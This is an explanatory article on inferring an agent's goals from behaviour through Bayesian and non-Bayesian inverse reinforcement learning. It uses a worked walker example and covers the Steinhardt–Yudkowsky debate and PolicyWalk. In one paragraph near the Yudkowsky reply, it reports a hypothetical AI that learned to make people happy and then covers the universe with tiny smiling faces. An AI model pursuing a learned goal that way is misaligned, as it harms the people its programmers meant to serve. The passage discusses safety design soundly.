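# Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods for inferring an agent's goals from data

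## The problem of inferring goals from behaviour

Goal inference uses a record of what a person, animal or machine did to work out what it was trying to achieve. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have developed methods for this, largely in separate literatures. Machine learning researchers usually call the task inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

Bayesian methods start with a probability for each goal under consideration and update those probabilities using the observed behaviour. Non-Bayesian methods do not use starting probabilities. Depending on the method, they return a single best estimate, a set of goals that the behaviour does not rule out, or a procedure with a guaranteed error rate. The two approaches use the same data, share most of their assumptions, and sometimes involve the same calculation.

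### Why the goal is missing from the data

In this literature, an agent is anything that an observer watches and assumes is choosing its actions to pursue a goal. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives some everyday examples. A labour economist sees workers choose between job offers and wants to know what they value in a job. A health economist sees which treatments physicians choose and wants to know how they weigh risk against benefit. Both economists have records of decisions, but the records don't include the reasons for them.

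In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. Its records contain the situation, the action and the reward that followed, and the task is to find behaviour that earns a lot of reward (Arora and Doshi, 2018, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the records contain only situations and actions, and the task is to find the reward. Statisticians call such a quantity latent because it shapes the data but never appears in them. Recording more behaviour, or recording it more accurately, would not add the reward to the data. Asking the agent helps if it can talk, but its answer is another action, which depends on what it wants from the conversation as well as on the truth.

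A machine that copies behaviour can fail after a small change in its surroundings, whereas one that has inferred the goal behind the behaviour can work out a new way to reach it. Arora and Doshi use the example of a car merging onto a crowded freeway to show why the goal might be inferred rather than written by hand. An engineer could give the car one point for every action that brings its speed closer to that of the traffic and subtract one for every action that does the opposite. But this leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, and each addition has to be tuned against the others. Recordings of real drivers are easier to obtain. In a well-known early application, engineers used inverse reinforcement learning to learn an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used those preferences to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced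 manoeuvres.

Sometimes an agent's goal is of interest for its own sake. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of poker programs, which could play better against weak human opponents if given information about how much those opponents care about money or particular hands.

### From goals to actions

A goal can be a target, such as a place to reach. More often researchers write it as a reward function, which assigns a number, the reward, to each state of the world or each action. The observer assumes the agent seeks a high total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Demonstrations are the recorded situations and actions from which the observer infers the goal.

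An agent's goals cannot be inferred from demonstrations alone. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that inferring a reward function from a policy requires an assumption about how the two are related. This assumption, the behavioural model, specifies how a goal gives rise to actions, including how often the agent errs.

The goals an observer infers from behaviour depend on the kinds of goals the observer's model allows. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the example of a woman who walks down the street, stops, turns, and runs the other way. She may be heading for one destination very erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished one errand, such as posting a letter, and set off for the next. An observer whose model allows only one fixed destination must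 accept the first explanation and treat her movements as noisy. An observer can consider the other two only if the model lets goals change or have stages.

The most common behavioural model is the noisily rational model, which researchers also call the Boltzmann or softmax model. Better actions are more likely, exponentially so, but no action is impossible:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here s is the situation and a is an action. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts well from then on, so it depends on the goal. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the probability of each action is its value on the right-hand side divided by the sum of those values over all available actions. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain. Only differences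 in Q affect the probabilities. If one action is better than another by one unit, the agent is exp(β) times as likely to take it, whether the two values are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100.

The exponential form can be derived in at least two ways. Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, derive it from the principle of maximum entropy, under which one chooses the least committal probabilities that agree with what one knows. If the observer knows only the average value that the agent's choices achieve, the least committal policy with that average is the Boltzmann policy. They interpret β as the degree of rationality that the observer ascribes to the agent.

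Economists derive the same softmax formula without assuming that the agent makes errors. In their models, which *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) reviews, the agent always takes the best option, but each option carries an extra payoff that the agent knows and the observer does not. If these hidden payoffs follow the skewed Gumbel distribution, the choices appear to the observer to follow the softmax formula. The same formula therefore fits two explanations of an odd action. Baker and colleagues attribute it to noise in how the agent carries out its plan, while the economists attribute it to a reason the observer could not see.

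### The walker and the two gates

To illustrate these definitions, suppose a walker leaves a walled neighbourhood each morning by the North gate or the South gate. The observer considers four possible goals: the park, the lake, the station and the bakery. The park and the lake are beyond the North gate, the station is beyond the South gate, and the bakery is equally close by either. The walker has the same goal every morning. A walker who wants the park, the lake or the station takes the correct gate with probability 0.9, while one who wants the bakery takes each gate with probability 0.5.

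This is the noisily rational model with specific numbers. If the right gate is worth 1 and the wrong gate 0, the walker is exp(β) times as likely to take the right one. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore give exp(β) = 9, or β ≈ 2.2. For the bakery, both gates are worth the same, so the formula gives each a probability of 0.5 whatever β is.

Over three mornings the observer sees North, North, South. The likelihood of a goal is the probability of this behaviour if the agent had that goal.

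| Goal | Right gate | Chance of North each morning | Likelihood of North, North, South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | North | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 |
| Lake | North | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 |
| Station | South | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 |
| Bakery | Either | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 |

Multiplying the probabilities of the mornings' choices together relies on an assumption, which Ramachandran and Amir state for their own method. They assume that the agent follows one policy, which does not change with time or earlier events, and that it is trying to collect reward rather than explore. Each choice is then separate evidence and the order does not matter, so South, North, North would have given the same four numbers. An observer who thought the walker's goal might change from day to day would have to give the most recent morning more weight.

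The last column gives the probability of the same behaviour under each of four goals, not the probability of each goal, so the four likelihoods need not add up to 1, and here they add up to 0.296. The bakery has the highest likelihood because a walker going there does not care which gate to use, so a mixed record is expected. A walker going to the park or the lake must have made one mistake in three mornings, and one going to the station must have made two.

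### Prior, posterior and identified set

To get from likelihoods to probabilities of goals, one needs to know how probable each goal was to begin with. That is the prior. The posterior is the probability of each goal after seeing the data, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(goal | behaviour) = P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal) / P(behaviour)

The first factor on the right is the likelihood and the second is the prior. The denominator is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the goals, which makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. It is the same for every goal, so one can ignore it when comparing two. An observer who knows the neighbourhood might think, before watching, that the park is twice as probable as the bakery. The behaviour is 0.081 / 0.125 ≈ 0.65 times as likely if the walker is going to the park as if the walker is going to the bakery, so afterwards the park is about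 2 × 0.65 = 1.3 times as probable. This observer still favours the park, although the bakery has the higher likelihood.

A disagreement like this between prior and likelihood is expected with only three mornings of data, and more mornings would normally settle it. Some uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data, because several goals would still fit the agent's behaviour equally well. These goals form the identified set. If a walker is heading for the park, the identified set also contains the lake, because both goals produce the same behaviour at the gates.

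When the goals are reward functions rather than destinations, the identified set can be enormous. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal, and named the size of that set as a key difficulty. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under that reward.

### Where the methods came from

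Economists were the first to work on this problem. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studied how Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace engines. Rust chose this simple case to show how to estimate the payoffs behind a sequence of decisions when the decision-maker looks ahead and sees things the analyst does not. The approach became part of what economists call structural estimation, and models of this type are called dynamic discrete choice models.

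In computer science, Russell (1998) posed the problem and gave IRL its name in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. The task is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs where needed, and a model of its environment if one is available. Ng and Russell supplied the first algorithms two years later. Because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, they used a heuristic that favoured those under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir argued that a typical problem contains too little information to identify a single reward function, and proposed a probability distribution over reward functions instead. Their method also allowed for mistakes by the expert.

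Psychologists asked instead whether people do something like this in their heads. Baker and colleagues modelled an agent as a noisily rational planner, used Bayes' rule to infer its goals from its movements, and compared the results with human judgements. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched 99 short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. A cover story presented the dots as intelligent aliens. Each animation paused before the dot reached a goal, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The Bayesian model that best matched their ratings allowed the agent to change its goal occasionally along the way. An experiment this small and simple is a narrow base for claims about how people infer goals in everyday life, and the psychologists limited their conclusion to this simplified setting.

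Economics and machine learning developed different vocabularies for nearly the same mathematics. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey co-written by the economist known for his work on bus engine replacement, shows that the economists' model with hidden payoffs and a framework now common in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) yield the same softmax choice probabilities.

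### What counts as Bayesian

"Non-Bayesian" covers all other methods, which have little in common. Maximum likelihood returns the goal under which the behaviour was most probable, which for the walker is the bakery. Set estimates drop the goals that fit the behaviour too poorly and keep the rest; a plausible estimate here would drop the station and keep the other three. Worst-case methods look for a choice with a tolerable outcome whichever goal is true, and learning-theoretic methods calculate how many mornings of observation are needed to keep the error below a chosen size. Finally, a neural network trained only to predict might forecast the walker's next gate from the logs of thousands of other walkers without containing any explicit list of goals.

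"Bayesian" can refer to the use of Bayes' rule, an undisputed theorem of probability, or to a theory of knowledge. In that theory, a rational person has a degree of belief in every proposition and revises it by Bayes' rule. Someone can use the rule without accepting the theory. For example, an engineer can treat the prior as a setting to adjust and judge the whole procedure by how often it infers the correct goal.

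In economics, Norets and Shimizu (2022) use Bayesian computation in *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* largely for practical reasons: their likelihood has many peaks, and a prior helps keep the model from becoming too complex. They note that the same output can also be used to compute confidence sets, which are non-Bayesian. Whichever goal is true, the procedure for building a confidence set produces sets that contain that goal in at least a stated share of repetitions.

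A non-Bayesian method can also be equivalent to a Bayesian one. Ng and Russell's algorithm has no explicit prior, but it favours wide margins and penalises large rewards. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, the algorithm returns the most probable reward function under their own Bayesian model, provided that the model uses a Laplacian prior. This prior favours rewards close to zero and corresponds to the algorithm's penalty on large rewards.

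## Deciding what a good answer must guarantee

Two observers can watch the same walker, assume the same behavioural model and still infer different goals, because they want different things from an answer. Bayesians want beliefs that are consistent with one another and the lowest error averaged over the prior. Frequentists and learning theorists want a limit on error that holds whichever goal is true. Sprenger, a philosopher of statistics, writes that Bayesians care about the credibility of a hypothesis given the evidence, while frequentists care about the reliability of the procedure behind the conclusion.

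### Two ways to score a procedure

Both standards start from the same quantity. A decision rule gives an answer for every record the observer might see, and a loss measures how bad an answer is if a given goal is the true one. The risk of a rule is its average loss over the records that a goal might produce:

risk(goal, rule) = Σ P(record | goal) × loss(goal, the rule's answer to that record)

The sum runs over all possible records. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs 0, the risk is the error rate. *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) treats the problem as a game between nature and a decision maker, in which every rule has one risk for each possible truth. To rank rules, the observer has to reduce each rule's risks to a single number. A Bayesian uses their average, weighted by the prior, while the minimax approach uses the largest risk and picks a rule that makes it as small as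 possible.

The Bayesian calculation is easier than the minimax one because it can be done for the observed record alone. The observer computes the posterior given that record and picks the answer with the lowest expected loss. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, that is the most probable goal. To find a minimax rule, the observer has to choose answers for all possible records together, because changing one answer can change which goal is the worst case.

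Minimax risk is one of several guarantees that need no prior. Another is the stated coverage of a confidence set, whereas a Bayesian credible set holds a stated share of the posterior. Under a PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantee, enough data keeps the error below a chosen size with a chosen probability. For the walker, 17 mornings are enough to keep the chance of a wrong guess below 5%. The observer guesses north after 13 or more Norths, the station after 4 or fewer, and the bakery otherwise. The error rate is then 2.2% if the walker is going north or to the station, and 4.9% if going to the bakery. A regret bound limits how much worse an observer does than someone who knew the truth could have done, or than the best of a given set of advisers.

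### Error rates for the walker

With only three mornings of data, the choice of standard matters a lot. The park and the lake count as one "north" goal here, so the chance of North each morning is 0.9 if the goal is north, 0.1 if it is the station and 0.5 if it is the bakery.

After seeing North, North, South, an observer who uses maximum likelihood picks the bakery. A Bayesian whose prior is 0.6 for north, 0.3 for the station and 0.1 for the bakery multiplies the likelihoods by the prior, gets 0.0486 for north, 0.0027 for the station and 0.0125 for the bakery, and picks north.

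| Norths in three mornings | Maximum likelihood guess | Bayesian guess |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | North | North |
| 2 | Bakery | North |
| 1 | Bakery | Station |
| 0 | Station | Station |

This Bayesian never guesses the bakery, because three mornings of evidence can't overcome a prior of 0.1, even when the record is mixed. Each observer's error rate is the sum of the probabilities of the records on which that observer is wrong. For example, if the walker is going north, maximum likelihood is right only after three Norths, so it errs with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. The last two rows of the table cover a hypothetical population of walkers with different goals.

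| True goal, or shares of north, station and bakery | Maximum likelihood error | Bayesian error |
|---|---|---|
| North | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| Station | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| Bakery | 25% | 100% |
| 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as in the prior | 26.9% | 12.5% |
| 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 | 26.1% | 51.4% |

The Bayesian makes fewer than half as many mistakes as maximum likelihood if the prior matches the population, but about twice as many if half the walkers want bread. Maximum likelihood is mediocre in every case. The minimax rule is nearly the same as maximum likelihood, except that on a mixed record it goes with the majority of the mornings about 2% of the time. That small change brings the error rate to 26.6% for all three goals.

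No rule in the table is best overall, and more calculation would not identify one. *The trouble with Bayes (draft)* illustrates this with an observer who must declare a coin fair or weighted after ten flips. How well each rule performs depends on the coin's true bias, which the observer is trying to infer. A prior settles which rule is best by giving each one a single average score.

The 51.4% comes from a bad prior, not from Bayes' rule. A Bayesian whose prior was 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 would have made the same guesses as maximum likelihood, and no rule does better than 26.1% in that population. More data would also help. After 17 mornings, the Bayesian with the original prior misses 14.3% of bakery walkers rather than all of them.

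The two standards also differ on whether it matters why the observer stopped watching. Suppose the plan had been to watch until the first South instead of for three mornings, and the record was again North, North, South. Its probability under each goal is unchanged, so the Bayesian's posterior is unchanged. This is an instance of the likelihood principle, under which data bear on a question only through their likelihood. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* lists adherence to this principle among the supposed reasons Bayesian reasoning is superior. Maximum likelihood still gives the bakery as its answer. But its error rates under the new plan are 27.1% for north, 10% for the station and 62.5% for the bakery, because a bakery walker now has an even chance of ending the observation on the first morning. A frequentist therefore needs to know the plan to state an error rate.

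### Dutch books

The best-known argument that beliefs should be probabilities involves betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The argument has four premises:

1. A person's degree of belief in a claim is the price at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true.
2. The person will take either side of any bet at those prices, and any combination of such bets.
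3. If the prices break the rules of probability, some combination of those bets is a Dutch book.
4. A rational person does not have beliefs that commit them to a certain loss.

A rational person's degrees of belief therefore obey the rules of probability. Suppose an observer values the tickets for north, the station and the bakery at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. A bookmaker sells the observer all three for 1.10. Exactly one of them pays out, so the observer gets back 1 and loses 0.10 wherever the walker is going. If the prices had added up to 0.9, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets from the observer and made the same profit.

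The claim that a Dutch book exists is a theorem, and so is its converse, that nobody can make a Dutch book against someone whose prices obey the rules. *Cooking the Dutch Books* points out that neither theorem shows how large the loss is, only that it is greater than zero.

The other premises are easier to reject. People can turn down bets, and most observers of a walker never face a bookmaker. *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, an essay by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, raises a further objection. It imagines a trader about to run a program that will make thousands of dollars, when someone demands extra checks that no subset of the trades loses money. The checks would slow the program down, and the trader would do better to write the next profitable one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, replied in the comments that the issue was correctness,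 not profit. He argued that if a method of reasoning produces Dutch books even with unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge, some of its answers must be wrong.

Yudkowsky's reply is a good reason to reject the prices 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. It doesn't help us choose between the priors 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, 0.2, 0.5. Both are coherent, though one leads to twice as many errors as the other in a population where half the walkers want bread. It is also coherent to be certain that every walker is going to the bakery. The argument also covers only prices at a single time. We need another argument, about people who announce in advance how they will revise their prices, to show that tomorrow's prices should follow from today's by Bayes' rule.

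### Wald's complete class theorem

Abraham Wald's argument should carry more weight with a frequentist, because it relies on error rates instead of bets. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher for any possible truth and lower for at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. One observer looks only at the first morning and guesses north after North and the station after South. This observer errs 10% of the time if the walker is going north or to the station, and always if the walker is going to the bakery. The Bayesian in the table errs 2.8%, 2.8% and 100% of the time in the same three cases, so the Bayesian's rule dominates, and nobody has a reason to prefer the rule that ignores two mornings.

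Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, identified a class of rules such that, under weak conditions, for any rule outside the class, some rule inside it has risk at least as low whatever the truth. Complete class theorems connect such classes with priors. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, summarise these theorems as showing that, under strong mathematical conditions, every admissible rule is the Bayesian rule for some prior.

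*Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) sketches a simple geometric reason for this. Each rule for the walker is a point whose three coordinates are its error rates for north, the station and the bakery. An observer can toss a coin to decide which of two rules to follow, and the result lies on the straight line between their points, so the points for all rules form a solid shape without dents. An admissible rule sits on the lower surface, where no coordinate can fall unless another rises, and a flat sheet can touch the shape there from below. The tilt of the sheet gives each coordinate a weight. Once scaled to add up to 1, these weights are a prior under which no rule has a lower average error.

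Someone who wants an admissible rule therefore needs to consider only Bayesian rules, but the prior in the theorem need not be one that anybody believes. Maximum likelihood is the Bayesian rule for a prior of one third on each goal. The minimax rule is a Bayesian rule for a prior of about 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24, the prior under which the walker's goal is hardest to guess. An observer who follows the minimax rule might be quite sure that few people want bread. In a population with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that observer would err 26.6% of the time when 12.5% was achievable. Both columns of the table show admissible rules, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

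Steinhardt objects that admissible rules are like local optima, many of which are bad, and he would rather have a rule that is slightly improvable but close to the best. The walker example supports him. Suppose an observer uses maximum likelihood but, one time in ten, names one of the three goals at random. The error rates for the three goals are 31.1%, 31.1% and 29.2%. Plain maximum likelihood dominates this rule, so it is inadmissible. But in the population where half the walkers want bread, this observer errs 30.1% of the time and the admissible Bayesian errs 51.4%.

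The theorem holds for the walker, with three goals and eight possible records. But according to *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016), Bayesian rules generally do not form a complete class when the set of possible truths is not compact, which roughly means that it is unbounded or missing some of its edges. Reward functions that can take any real value form an unbounded set. Duanmu and colleagues restore the link between admissible and Bayesian rules without conditions like compactness, but only by allowing priors that give some possibilities an infinitesimal probability, smaller than any ordinary positive number. They also caution that a Bayesian rule can be inadmissible if several rules tie for the lowest average risk.

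### Steinhardt's case for guarantees

Steinhardt had earlier argued that Bayesian and frequentist methods are tools for different jobs, but his *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* is deliberately one-sided. A typical frequentist method, he writes, assumes that at least one model in a given set predicts well, and guarantees to do nearly as well as that model. A Bayesian method, on his account, assumes that nature drew the truth from the prior, and guarantees to do at least as well as any other method. He thinks the Bayesian assumption is almost always false. A Bayesian can answer that the prior describes the observer's uncertainty rather than how nature works, but then the guarantee covers only the performance the observer expects. In the walker example, the observer expected to err 12.5% of the time but would have erred 51.4% of the time in the other population.

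His main example is online learning, where predictions and outcomes alternate and the method makes no assumption about how the outcomes arise. Someone bets on a series of horse races after seeing how other people have bet. After a fairly small number of races, the bettor can be sure of having done almost as well as the best of the others, even if there are a billion of them. One standard method gives every adviser a weight, starting with equal weights. After each race it multiplies each weight by exp(−η × loss), where η sets the speed of learning, and it follows the advisers in proportion to their weights. If losses lie between 0 and 1, there are N advisers and η suits the number of races T, the expected regret is at most

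√(T ln N / 2)

For a billion advisers, the bound is about 0.10 per race after 1,000 races and 0.03 after 10,000. It holds even if an opponent who knows the method arranges the races. A Bayesian whose model of the opponent is wrong has no such protection. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent with a copy of a deterministic Bayesian player's program could predict every move and win every round.

The guarantee is relative to the best adviser, so it has little value if all the advisers are bad. The method works like Bayes' rule when η is 1 and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that an adviser gave to what happened. It then multiplies each adviser's weight by that probability, as Bayes' rule does to a prior. Steinhardt notes this and adds that other measures of loss lead to other updates.

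He also argues that Bayesian methods can be too slow. Suppose a researcher has many possible explanatory factors and knows that only a few matter, but not which ones. Checking every combination quickly becomes impossible. A non-Bayesian method instead minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the total absolute size of the coefficients. If the measurements are suitably random, this method finds the exact answer with very high probability.

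### Yudkowsky's reply

In his comments on the essay, Yudkowsky said that Steinhardt had misunderstood what Bayesianism is for. He sees it as a background theory of knowledge rather than a set of algorithms, and thinks that when a frequentist algorithm works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. He saw the fast method for finding the few relevant factors as one way to search for a point that Bayesian theory already rates highly, and said he would use it himself. To change his mind, someone would have to refute the theorems behind Bayesianism, including the Dutch book theorem, and produce an alternative that survived the same scrutiny. He said he understood the complete class theorem least of these, and that it probably had little to do with his real reasons.

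The penalty on the size of coefficients is a good test of this view. A Laplacian prior, like the one Ramachandran and Amir used for rewards, leads to the same penalty, so the method has a Bayesian explanation. But a coefficient drawn from that prior is almost never exactly zero, while most coefficients in the researcher's problem are. The prior therefore describes the problem badly, and the frequentist analysis better explains why the method succeeds.

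Another participant in the discussion offered an algorithm with no known Bayesian explanation. It infers causal structure from which variables are independent of each other. For some patterns of independence, the commenter knew of nobody who could write down the likelihood, which Bayes' rule requires. Such cases need not refute Yudkowsky's claim, which is about what an unlimited reasoner could do in principle, but the claim offers little help to a researcher who has to choose a method now.

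In the same exchange, Yudkowsky asked how a guarantee based on past behaviour would hold for an AI that had always produced smiles by making people happy, and then became capable of covering the universe with tiny smiling faces. He suggested a Bayesian system that learns what its programmers want and asks them when its model is ambiguous. Steinhardt sketched a frequentist equivalent, an online learner with an extra "query programmer" action that always carries a small fixed penalty. He said his sketch needed about as much further work as Yudkowsky's. Neither had a worked-out method, so the exchange shows only that either approach could let an AI ask its programmers questions.

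### When the truth is outside the model

Some of this dispute has a mathematical answer, at least for prediction. Ryabko (2019) studied forecasters who give probabilities for the next item in a sequence, in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*. A forecaster's loss is their expected logarithmic penalty minus that of someone who knows the true probabilities. A Bayesian forecaster averages the forecasts of all the models in a set, weighting each forecast by its model's current probability.

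Assume first that the true process is in the set. Ryabko proved that for any forecaster ρ, and any set of processes whatever, there is a Bayesian forecaster ν that does nearly as well on every process μ in the set:

Lₙ(μ, ν) ≤ Lₙ(μ, ρ) + 8 log n + O(log log n)

Lₙ is the total loss over n observations, logarithms are base 2, and the last term grows more slowly than log n. After 1,000 observations, 8 log n is about 80 bits, or 0.08 bits per observation. The average difference per observation approaches zero as n grows. Ryabko showed that some Bayesian forecaster attains the minimax long-run loss, the lowest worst-case average that any method can achieve. A frequentist who wants this guarantee can therefore get it from a Bayesian method. Like Wald's theorem, the result shows that a suitable prior exists, but finding one is a separate problem.

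If the true process may lie outside the set, the aim changes from low loss to low regret against the best model in the set. A Bayesian still does well when the list of models is finite. Suppose an observer gives the bakery a prior of 0.1 and forecasts the walker's next gate. The observer never falls more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits behind someone who always assumes the bakery, however long they watch and whatever the walker does, because the observer's probability for any record is at least 0.1 times its probability under the bakery model. Ryabko gives the same argument for any countable list. However, good forecasts do not guarantee that the inferred goal is correct. A walker who goes north in sunshine and south in rain might look like a bakery walker without wanting bread.

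For larger sets of models, the Bayesian guarantee can fail completely. Ryabko constructed a set with a separate model for every sequence in a huge collection. Each model makes reasonable forecasts as long as the data follow its own sequence, and useless ones after any departure. A Bayesian must spread the prior over so many models that the extra loss from finding the right one keeps growing, and on some data the total loss is about twice that of a simple forecaster outside the set. The regret then grows in proportion to the number of observations for every prior over the set. Ryabko argues that non-Bayesian ways of combining the models fail on the same example too. He recommends making the set large enough to include the truth, even if the forecasts can then never become perfect.

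### Bayesian tools with frequentist guarantees

Many statisticians use Bayesian methods to find an answer and frequentist ones to check it. *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, defends Bayesian inference but argues that methods must be compared by frequentist evaluation. This involves choosing a realistic model of the data and a range of plausible true values, then testing how each method performs across them. The post also criticises classical corrections for testing many hypotheses at once, because they protect against the case in which every effect is exactly zero, which hardly ever arises. Guaranteeing performance for every possible truth, including those not worth worrying about, can make a method worse in the cases that matter.

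Xu and Zeevi (2023), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning*, put Bayesian posteriors to work inside a method with a frequentist guarantee. They study problems such as the multi-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the payoff of the chosen one. The usual Bayesian method, Thompson sampling, starts with a fixed prior, draws a possible world from the posterior in each round, and takes the action that would be best in that world. Xu and Zeevi's method creates a new belief in every round by maximising this quantity:

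expected regret − (1/η) × information gain − (1/η) × distance from a reference distribution

The belief describes a world in which the player is likely to do badly and learn little, without moving too far from the reference distribution. In one version, that reference is the posterior from the previous round. The player acts, sees the payoff and applies Bayes' rule to the belief. The resulting posterior gives the probabilities for the next action. With K options and T rounds, the regret grows no faster than √(K T log K), even if an adversary sets the payoffs. The player needs no prior knowledge of the environment.

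These beliefs exist only to generate good actions, and nobody has to hold them. The result therefore supports using Bayes' rule to design procedures but leaves open whether rational people must have priors. In Xu and Zeevi's experiments with payoffs of 0 or 1, the method did about as well as Thompson sampling when the environment stayed the same, and better when it changed.

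## Computing a probability distribution over goals

To compute the posterior, a Bayesian observer lists the possible goals, gives each a prior probability, works out how an agent with each goal would act, computes the likelihood of the observed behaviour under each goal, then multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the walker, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. It is much harder when the goals are reward functions, because there are infinitely many of them and each requires its own planning calculation. Much of the research on Bayesian IRL is about making the posterior feasible to compute.

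### The calculation for the walker

The list contains the park, the lake, the station and the bakery. An observer who knows nothing about the neighbourhood might give each a prior of 0.25. A better-informed observer might believe that 60% of walkers go north, nearly all of them to the park, and use priors of 0.576 for the park, 0.024 for the lake, 0.3 for the station and 0.1 for the bakery.

In the third step, the observer solves a planning problem for each goal to work out how much each gate is worth to a walker with that goal. Here the map is enough to determine these values, and the likelihoods of North, North, South are the same as before. The observer then multiplies each goal's likelihood by its prior and divides by the sum of these products, which is 0.074 for the uniform prior and 0.0638 for the informed one.

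| Goal | Likelihood | Uniform prior | Posterior | Informed prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 0.081 | 0.25 | 0.274 | 0.576 | 0.731 |
| Lake | 0.081 | 0.25 | 0.274 | 0.024 | 0.030 |
| Station | 0.009 | 0.25 | 0.030 | 0.3 | 0.042 |
| Bakery | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.422 | 0.1 | 0.196 |

The first observer thinks the bakery is the most probable goal, and the second thinks the park is. They disagree much less about what the walker will do next. Each observer predicts tomorrow's gate by averaging the probability of North under each of the four goals, weighted by its posterior. The first gets 0.71 and the second gets 0.79.

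### Sampling reward functions

Now suppose the agent moves around a board of 64 squares, and its goal is a reward function that gives each square a number. Even if each number could take only ten values, there would be 10⁶⁴ reward functions to list. If the numbers can be any real numbers, the total in the last step becomes an integral over 64 dimensions, which in general nobody can compute exactly.

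Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids computing the total. It moves among the possible goals so that, in the long run, it spends time at each in proportion to its posterior probability. For the walker with the uniform prior, the program starts at some goal, say the bakery, and picks one of the other three at random, say the park. The park's posterior is 0.081 / 0.125 = 0.648 times the bakery's, so the program moves there with probability 0.648 and otherwise stays. It always accepts a move to a more probable goal. After many steps, the program will have spent about 42% of its time at the bakery and 27% at the park. Each step uses only the ratio of two goals' posteriors, so the total cancels.

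The first Bayesian IRL algorithm, which Ramachandran and Amir called PolicyWalk, applies this idea to reward functions. It restricts the rewards to a fine grid of values and proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a reward function at random and compute the best policy for it.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward function on the grid at random.
3. Compute what every action would be worth under the new rewards to an agent that kept following the old policy.
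4. If some action now beats the one the old policy recommends, update the policy until it is the best for the new rewards.
5. Compare the posterior probabilities of the two reward functions, and move to the new one with probability equal to their ratio, or with certainty if the ratio is above 1.
6. Return to step 2.

Step 4 requires planning because the likelihood depends on Q(s, a), which assumes that the agent follows the best policy after its first action. A higher reward on one square can change the best route from every other square, so the program has to check the whole policy before it can compare two reward functions. PolicyWalk reduces the computation by starting from the old policy. Neighbouring reward functions usually have similar best policies, so a few rounds of improvement are enough. But the program may need thousands of samples, and in a large environment even a few rounds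 for each sample take a lot of computation.

A random walk may also need a very large number of samples to cover the space. Ramachandran and Amir proved that PolicyWalk gets close to the posterior in a number of steps that grows as N² log(1/ε), where N is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. The proof requires a uniform prior and rewards no larger than about 1/N. They call the second condition harmless because the rewards can be scaled back up afterwards, but smaller rewards also shrink the differences in Q, so a noisily rational agent with the same β chooses almost at random when N is large. If β grows with N to compensate, the bound in the proof grows exponentially. The theorem therefore gives little assurance that PolicyWalk will converge quickly on large problems with a reliable agent.

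Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk in random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of imperfect expert. One had stopped learning before it found the best policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm, and the policies it produced lost less reward. It achieved these results even though its uniform prior was somewhat wrong, since the true rewards came from a Gaussian distribution.

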